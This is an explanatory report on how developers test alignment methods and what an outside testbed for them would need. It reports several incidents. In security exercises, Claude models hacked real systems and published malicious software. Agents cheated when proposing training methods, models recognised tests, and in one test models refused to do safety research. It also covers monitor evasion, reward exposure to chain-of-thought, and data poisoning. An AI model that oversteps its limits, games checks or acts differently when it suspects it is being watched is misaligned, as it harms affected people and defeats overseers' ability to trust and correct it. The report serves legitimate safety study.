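Even perfect adoption of current methods might not be enough to align much more capable AI. Researchers disagree about this, and their disagreement became public in June 2026 with *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, a short post by two AI safety researchers. The post argued that most safety researchers work only indirectly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for example by evaluating models or studying how misalignment arises. It listed only a few groups that clearly work on the problem directly, but allowed that production alignment, which makes current models behave well, might help too. The two researchers later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they were not confident about where to draw the line between direct and indirect work.

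One commenter estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, and expected research on supervising hard tasks, on how training generalises and on models' internal workings to remain useful as AI improves. Many researchers hope to align systems slightly more capable than people, then use those systems to help align their successors. The commenter warned that this approach could fail if AI began to improve very rapidly, and thought the field undervalues methods designed to work at any level of capability.

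Another commenter set out the case against counting production work. Methods for current models may reveal little about superintelligence, and teams that want quick results will be drawn to techniques that work only because the model is weak. Others replied that engineers have usually learned by building things and correcting their mistakes. A sceptic objected that the first serious mistake with a superintelligent system might be fatal, so nobody could correct it.

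Part of the disagreement is about whether a method needs to work at any level of capability. That is much harder than making one work for the first superintelligent systems, which might be enough if those systems had time to help align the next ones. Some methods may also scale better than others. Human feedback depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, so it should become less reliable as models surpass them. A better understanding of how models generalise has no such obvious limit.

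Developers could apply the same method to each new generation of models and record whether its benefit shrinks. A steady decline would suggest that the method will help later models even less, but a steady benefit would be less conclusive, because the next model might be the first that could deceive its testers.

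## How can developers tell whether a method works in the real pipeline?

A record of which methods worked is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A model may score well because it will behave well in use, or because its training resembled the test, it recognised the test, or the developer ran too few trials to see a failure. A method that passes can still fail later if someone makes a mistake in the training code.

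### Training on the test

Anthropic's synthetic dilemmas show how a test score can improve more than the model does. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the test, its misconduct rate fell from 22% to 15%. When the example answers explained their ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

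Misconduct in held-out automated audits did not fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so a developer with only this test would have thought the problem nearly solved. But in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in other ways.

Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations, in which only the user faces a dilemma, matched the best test result from training on the dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The advice conversations look so little like the test that familiarity with its scenarios is unlikely to explain the gain.

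Kutasov and colleagues do consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a model's weakness to one trick for getting around its rules. A test for that fault covers the whole problem, whereas the blackmail test covered only one example of a much wider problem.

A developer can also overfit a test without training on it, by trying many fixes and keeping whichever scores best. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company tries to avoid this. Staff do not tune fixes against audits or monitoring of real use. When either reveals a problem, they build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and compare possible fixes on that. The training data for the fix has to differ from both this evaluation and the audit or monitoring data that revealed the problem.

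The separation is incomplete because the audits still influence training indirectly when Anthropic acts on their findings. Fixing problems this way also takes time. The blackmail fix took several months, and Anthropic left some other problems alone because it had not studied their causes well enough.

### Models that recognise tests

A test that developers keep apart from training can still mislead them if the model can tell it is a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of conventional test, the copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a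 file called "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test does not always consider whether it is being tested. In 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. But written reasoning may understate how often a model suspects a test. According to *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that the model suspected a test without writing this down in about 29% of transcripts.

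According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This makes alignment methods especially hard to judge, because they can increase that awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, said that some alignment training had at least doubled test awareness in OpenAI's o3. If a method makes a model both better behaved in tests and more likely to recognise them, the developer can't tell from the score how much of the improvement will appear in real use.

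### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from what people actually ask. OpenAI's system cards have reported results on "Challenging Prompts", taken from conversations in which an earlier model had misbehaved. These prompts help developers find weaknesses, but OpenAI picked them for their difficulty, so a model's failure rate on them does not show how often it will fail in ordinary use.

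Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore tested a method they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for known kinds of misconduct, and look for new kinds.
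4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release, then check the forecast against real conversations with the new model.

This is close to a parallel run in weather forecasting, except that a model's reply changes what the user writes next, while a forecast does not change the weather. The simulation covers only one reply, and in early experiments, simulating more replies did little to improve the forecasts.

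The researchers tried it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misconduct. When the rate of one kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the kinds of misconduct that the Challenging Prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

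The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. But it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging for anyone evaluating a new alignment method, since such a method is meant to change the model's behavior.

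The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own users' messages in the simulation. The results suggested that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. If the simulation had copied the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main difference.

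The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. On three measures, the rate of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

AI agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. It had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A detector trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the rate was 11.6%.

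A developer could evaluate a single method the same way, by training one model with it and one without, then having both answer the same messages. OpenAI instead compared whole releases, which differed in many ways at once.

#### Can outsiders run these tests?

Only developers have recent private conversations, so OpenAI researchers also tested a public substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misconduct with those in private data.

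The public conversations gave a rough idea of which failures were common and which were rare. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misconduct most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

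Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often another model found any fault in their WildChat replies. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to bring out serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know why the rankings agree so closely. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or refusing harmless requests.

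### How many trials does a test need?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million daily conversations would have about 3,000 failures a day. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the limit falls to 0.003%, the figure Sheahan and Carroll give for their study. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

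It takes more trials to show that a method has reduced a failure rate that was already low. If the rate is *p*₁ without the method and *p*₂ with it, the number of trials needed for each model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

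| Failure rate without the method | Failure rate with it | Trials needed for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 15% | About 480 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | About 235,000 |

Early improvements are therefore much easier to confirm than later ones. Halving a failure rate of 2% is a worthwhile gain, but a developer that ran only a few hundred trials would usually miss it. Williams and colleagues suggest testing on conversations that are more likely to cause rare failures, then correcting the estimated failure rate for that selection.

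The formulas also assume that the trials are independent and represent real use. A developer who runs one blackmail scenario a thousand times gets a precise failure rate for that scenario but learns little about others.

Scores differ by chance between training runs, and running more trials on the same models cannot correct for this. If *s* is the standard deviation of scores between runs of the same recipe and *d* is the method's true effect, a developer needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² runs with the method and as many without it to detect the effect. When *d* equals *s*, that means 32 runs in total. Nobody would train 32 full-size models to test one method, so developers have to rely on smaller models or on short training runs that branch from a shared checkpoint.

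### When private reasoning reached the reward

Testing a method carefully before adopting it does not protect a developer from mistakes in the training code. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. As with deliberative alignment, the reward should not depend on the reasoning, or a model may learn to hide a plan to cheat instead of dropping it.

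In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that the company still avoided training on the model's reasoning. The following April, Anthropic disclosed in its risk update for Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had trained and released without noticing it.

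Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another, earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples but was concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to the reward signal, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid this. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

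Redwood thought that checking what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. Redwood guessed that the check would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to prevent such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, because 100 random episodes would include an affected one at most about 1% of the time. For large-scale checks, Redwood suggested changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the reward changed.

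Redwood also credited Anthropic with disclosing the errors itself, and noted that the company's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on the written reasoning. Redwood did not think the errors were typical of Anthropic's safety work. It was mainly concerned that similar mistakes could be disastrous with more capable models.

It is unclear whether the 8% error did any harm. A reader of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that it probably had no effect, because the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed it, not on its reasoning. Someone replied that a model acting as judge would naturally mark down an episode in which it read a plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the reply, since the code that had access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models.

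Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected the model's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task without revealing it to a monitor. When the transcripts contained long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The error could have contributed to the increase, but so could the model's greater ability.

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed further exposure of models' reasoning to the reward calculation. According to a summary by the brokerage Webull, this happened in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic was introducing controls meant to bring the rate below 0.1%. During training, Anthropic also caught a separate bug in the training data that had taught Mythos 5 to carry out some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic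 Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them all.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake. Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built an automatic scanner, which found that some graders in past training runs had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear loss in how well monitors could detect misconduct from the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

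Redwood Research mostly agreed after seeing an early draft. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare to measure. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalised it only in those episodes, the penalty would apply to about 15 in every million episodes overall. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing OpenAI's overall measure.

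### What Anthropic's audit missed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve hacking a practice target to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

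In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository for Python. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic later showed the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

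Anthropic had seen milder forms of such biased reasoning and recklessness, but its pre-release audit had not found anything this severe. The audit had not included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the incident too. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

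Anthropic has since added three kinds of scenario to its routine tests, including exercises that the model can complete only by going outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but 150 runs are far too few to tell which of the two is better.

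These rates cannot be applied directly to real use, because the AI that runs the exercise tries to provoke misconduct. In every run with severe harm, the model's output also correctly identified at least part of the situation as fake. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better. Anthropic has also introduced monitors that stop a run when a model tries to escape its test environment, stricter rules for outside testing partners, and more tasks that train models to stay within limits.

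Anthropic had left tasks of that last kind out of Mythos 5's training. Some were ordinary tasks that Anthropic had made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation observed between runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic released that one.

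Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further with a larger set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness. The experiment used more of the tasks than the original version, which was also rewarded differently for asking questions, so the exact effect of leaving them out is unknown. But the original comparison was too weak to show that the tasks did nothing, and Anthropic had treated a difference within the noise as no difference.

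## What would a testbed for alignment methods need, and what exists already?

A testbed for alignment methods would let outside researchers test a method in a developer's training process, against a standard both sides set before seeing any results. No organisation is publicly known to offer this. But by late 2026, companies, universities and governments had built versions of most of the parts it would need, usually for other purposes.

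### A list of what developers need

The Joint Hurricane Testbed told applicants which problems forecasters most wanted solved. AI developers publish looser lists. Anthropic names research areas for its fellowship programme, such as AI security and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. It also gives applicants a longer list of recommended research directions. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, whose priorities included robustness and the oversight of AI agents. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

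Someone designing a training method needs more detail than this. In a useful list, a company might write that its coding agent reports unfinished work as finished in 2% of long tasks, and that it wants to halve this rate by changing the training data, with no more than a two-point loss on any of five named tests. Writing such entries would take little staff time, but each would reveal a fault that competitors or attackers could exploit. A host that several developers trusted could combine their lists and publish the result without company names.

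### A pipeline that outsiders can use

Fully open models are the closest thing AI has to a shared operational model. Ettinger and colleagues released all the training data for Olmo 3, along with smaller samples for low-budget experiments, including a midtraining sample of 10 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues released checkpoints (saved versions) of Instella-MoE from every major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family with a checkpoint for each post-training stage and all its training data open to inspection. With any of these, a researcher can add documents at midtraining, rerun the later stages and compare the result with the original.

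A funded group can afford the computing. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, training on the 10-billion-token sample takes about 360 chip-hours, or $720 at $2 per chip-hour. A full midtraining run of 100 billion tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000.

But open pipelines may differ a lot from commercial ones. Baines and colleagues used Olmo 3 data in their tests of alignment midtraining, with a tenth of the tokens in Olmo's full post-training. They warn that their methods may not match what companies do, and ask companies to be more open. For their reinforcement learning experiment they also needed a model that could already reason, so they used a shortcut called grafting. They trained a base model on the documents, measured how much each parameter changed, and added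 those changes to a public chat model built from the same base:

*W*(grafted) = *W*(chat) + *W*(documents) − *W*(base)

The grafted model combines both kinds of training. But the chat training was done on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the documents' effect would have survived chat training.

A developer could offer a more realistic test without publishing its recipe. Outsiders would submit a dataset, a set of prompts or a grading rule, and staff would apply it to a small model trained with the company's current recipe and return the scores. OpenAI did roughly this when it tried the documents Tice and colleagues released. This would work for most methods known to be in production, but not for those that require new training code.

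### A contact inside the developer

Fellowships already connect outsiders with company staff. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025. Staff propose projects, and each fellow works on one for four months with a mentor. More than 35% of past fellows later joined the company. For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow over the four months. The hurricane testbed spent about $100,000 a year on a typical project.

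Fellows in these programmes work with the company's researchers, but mostly without access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI says its fellows will get no access to internal systems. Some of the fellows' work still reaches products. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's rules) using only a few examples. Anthropic made this a key part of the safeguards it introduced for more dangerous models. However, the method protects a finished model, so it did not have to become part of the training process.

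Fellowships usually aim to produce a paper. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published their work, but does not say how many of their methods it then tried in production. The hurricane testbed's points of contact, by contrast, worked towards a decision on whether to use the method. A weather programme set up to prepare forecasters for a new generation of satellites went further. According to Ralph and colleagues, it stationed specialists in forecasting centres for long periods to train forecasters and collect their criticisms. An AI developer could create a similar role by assigning an employee to each outside project for perhaps a tenth of their working time, so ten projects would need the equivalent of one full-time post.

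### Tests on realistic data

The most developed joint work between a government and AI companies is on testing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test in which a model works as a coding agent inside an AI company and gets chances to sabotage safety research. The institute ran it on three Anthropic models, including an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. Two of the models often refused to do the research.

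To check whether the setting was realistic, AISI took tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran them through the simulation. Models could not reliably tell the simulated runs from the originals. When asked, however, they could distinguish the sabotage tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves were recognisable. An outside body can therefore build a convincing setting from its own records, without a developer's private conversations, but making the test tasks look ordinary is harder.

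Access also varies by company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5 in its comparison with Anthropic models. The researchers could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, so they were less likely to notice a hidden motive in GPT-5.

Other agreements cover more than testing finished models. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute. UK AISI says that it and its American counterpart also work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. None of these announcements mentions trials of outsiders' training methods, but the agreements show that companies will let a government body see confidential material, which such trials would require.

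### Readiness levels

*RAIL* (2026), which presents a program for grading AI systems automatically, reviews several existing readiness scales for AI. One has ten levels. People from several disciplines review a project before it moves up a level, and planned routes called "switchbacks" can send it back to an earlier one. Another scale came from interviews with defence experts, who considered the usual nine-level scale ineffective for AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a readiness framework with separate grades for alignment with the commander's intent, confidence from testing, governance, data and the readiness of the people involved. A low grade on any of the five can stop deployment, although an urgent need may justify going ahead with a known shortfall.

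These scales grade a whole system, whereas a testbed would have to grade a training method, and the grade would apply only to a particular pipeline and model generation. Switchbacks suit this well, because a method would automatically go back for retesting whenever there was a new model. Researchers and forecasters understood NOAA's level 8 differently, which suggests that each level should be defined by a specific test result.

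### A decision, and money for what follows

The hurricane centre's director gave outside researchers a decision on their method, but no AI developer publicly promises to do the same. Developers could, with little effort, name the person responsible for each trial and publish the outcome with a short reason. The developer has to make the decision because it is accountable for the model it releases.

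Research money is easier to find than money for adoption. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects in its first round. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing and advice from the institute's researchers. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, so demand was far higher than it ever was for the hurricane testbed. After that round, the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other grants.

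A testbed can't retain engineers or computers on project funding alone. Ralph and colleagues distinguish project funding from "core" funding, which keeps a testbed running. Weather testbeds typically began with $100,000 to $500,000, grew over two to four years, and then spent $1 million to $5 million a year, including both core and project funding. An alignment testbed would need core funding too, and the developer would have to pay for upkeep after adoption.

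### Automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents did much of what a testbed's applicants and technical staff would do. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 training methods to counter ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

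Each agent received a briefing that defined the fault, named three to five benchmarks and gave the target model's current scores. Outside researchers lack requests this specific. The target models were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on a fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitoring model checked the code. The agent could not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

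For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

*c* = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*). A method that closed 90% of one gap and 10% of another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, so agents needed to improve on every benchmark to score well. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

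The scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. A method failed only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. On a test of 1,000 questions with scores near 50%, each interval would extend about 3 points either way, so a method could lose nearly 6 points and still pass. A developer would probably want a stricter rule.

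#### What the agents achieved

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every fault in audits with Petri.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per fault.

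The agents cheated in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the monitor might miss cheating by a model that tried harder to hide it.

When the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. Each condition ran only once, so the drop may be due to chance, but it is some reason for a testbed to publish failed trials as well as successful ones.

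#### The missing step

The study's most production-like test used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

Anthropic calculates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison overstates the small dataset's advantage, because Sonnet 5 chose the dataset for its score on the same kind of Petri audit, and the audit covered only the ten faults, while production training has to deal with many others.

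Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In OpenAI's trial of alignment midtraining, most of the measured benefit disappeared at about this stage of training. A developer could test this by applying the best few methods before a long run of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, then repeating the audits.

The study also makes realistic trials of the best methods the main use for a testbed, because such trials are scarce and candidate methods for measurable faults are now cheap to produce. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, and training all 1,601 models took about 800 chip-hours.

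### An invented method, from application to upkeep

Suppose researchers write documents in which AI coding agents admit that they could not finish a task. The researchers claim that midtraining a model on these documents makes it report its work more accurately. This method and the thresholds below are made up. The costs for open models are based on Olmo 3's speeds and a price of $2 per chip-hour, and the other costs are guesses.

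| Stage | Entry condition | Stop or send back if | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Released data, a listed need, and a measure of success fixed in advance | No developer still has the problem | $5,000 | 2 weeks |
| Small open model, 7 billion parameters | Reviewers accept the application | False reports fall by less than a quarter on held-out tests, or any capability test drops by over 2 points | $22,000 | 6 weeks |
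| Large open model, 32 billion parameters | The small model improves | The benefit is gone before reinforcement learning, or less than half of it survives | $410,000 | 8 weeks |
| Trial in a copy of the developer's pipeline | A named contact, and a security check of the data | False reports do not fall in simulated real use, or the model recognises tests more often | $750,000 | 6 weeks |
| Proving ground | A named decision-maker and a date | The method conflicts with other training or delays the release | $1 million | 6 weeks |
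| Upkeep | The developer adopts the method | Two model generations in a row show no benefit | $100,000 per generation | Continuing |

The budget for the small-model stage covers three runs with the documents and three without. Each run uses the $720 midtraining sample and has $3,000 for later training and tests. By the usual formula for such comparisons, three runs per group can reliably detect only effects at least about 2.3 times as large as the normal variation between runs. This is acceptable because a weaker effect would be unlikely to justify the later stages.

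The large-model stage fills the gap that Chen and colleagues left. It has two runs with the documents and two without. Each run costs about $28,000 for midtraining, $18,000 for supervised fine-tuning, $2,000 for preference tuning and $54,000 for five days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. If the two versions behave alike after fine-tuning, the test ends there, which saves about $215,000. If the benefit appears but mostly vanishes during reinforcement learning, the method goes back to its inventors, who might add example conversations and apply again.

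The developer's trial begins with a security check because outside data could contain a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Research by UK AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning data in this way may be easier than people had thought. The trial then needs about 2,300 tasks per model to confirm that false reports have fallen from 2% to 1%.

The whole process takes about 28 weeks. Most methods should fail early, when testing them costs little. If 20 methods entered the small-model stage and five went on to the large model, two to a developer's trial and one to the proving ground, the testbed and developer would together spend about $5 million to get one method adopted. That is around 15 times what the hurricane testbed spent per accepted project, but less than twice the estimated cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model once.

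### Where the comparison with weather fails

#### Serious failures are rare

A developer can check its predictions of common, minor faults against real use, as OpenAI did with deployment simulation. It can't check predictions of catastrophic failures this way, because such failures may never have happened.

Weather researchers can evaluate a proposed satellite instrument before it is built. They treat one detailed simulation as if it were the real atmosphere, calculate what the instrument would have observed, and check whether those observations improve a forecast of the simulated weather. Ralph and colleagues describe a testbed for such experiments. AI researchers similarly train model organisms, which are models with deliberate faults, and a testbed could use them to check whether a method removes a known fault.

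But meteorologists can check their simulation against real weather, while nobody has a confirmed example of a highly capable model with dangerous hidden goals to check a model organism against. Planted faults therefore address only part of the objection. A method that removes an artificial fault might not work the same way on a natural one.

#### Developers compete

NOAA's researchers and forecasters worked for the same public, but AI developers sell rival products, and a method that one company pays to test may help another. Developers do cooperate when the results are public. For example, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. A testbed could publish everything from the open-model stages and only the final decision from each company's own trial. That would protect commercial information, but it would not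 give a company a reason to pay for the later stages.

#### Recipes are secret

If company staff run outsiders' data through the company's own training recipe, outsiders can test their methods without direct access to it. But when a method fails, its inventors can't tell whether the idea was wrong or whether it conflicted with another part of the training. The developer could help by disclosing a few facts, such as what share of the training data the outsiders' documents made up, how much reinforcement learning followed, and at which stage the benefit disappeared. Company staff would still have to develop any method that requires changes to the model's design or training code.

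#### Models change quickly

A hurricane project took two years, partly because it had to wait for hurricanes, whereas AI models change within months. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, named the speed of AI relative to governments as a leading worry.

This objection is easier to address through design than the others. Laboratories can run tests at any time of year, so a testbed could accept applications continuously and use standing contracts instead of a new funding round for each project. It could also test methods for future models. The satellite programme began in 2008, when launch was planned for 2015, and used existing satellites and computer models to give forecasters simulations of the future images. An alignment testbed would similarly use current models to stand in for future ones. It would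 have to repeat the large-model stage for each new generation, because a method that works on one may fail on the next.

#### Models may recognise a test

Unlike a storm, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A testbed can make its tests more realistic, as AISI did, and measure whether a method makes the model recognise tests more often. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that had this effect in their work on the Opus checkpoint.

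Neither precaution would expose a model that misbehaved only when it was confident of escaping detection. Souly and colleagues say that their tests might miss such a model. No arrangement of stages and decisions solves this problem, because there is no scientific method yet for detecting such models. The people running a testbed should therefore report that a successful method reduced particular faults under particular tests, and not certify the resulting model as safe.

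### Who could run it?

A developer could start a testbed soonest, because it already has the pipeline, the conversations and the authority to adopt a method. Anthropic, for example, could promise to test the five most promising methods from its fellowship each year in a copy of its pipeline. But the company would be judging methods that might embarrass it or delay a release, and outsiders would have to trust its account of the failures. Its results would also apply only to its own models.

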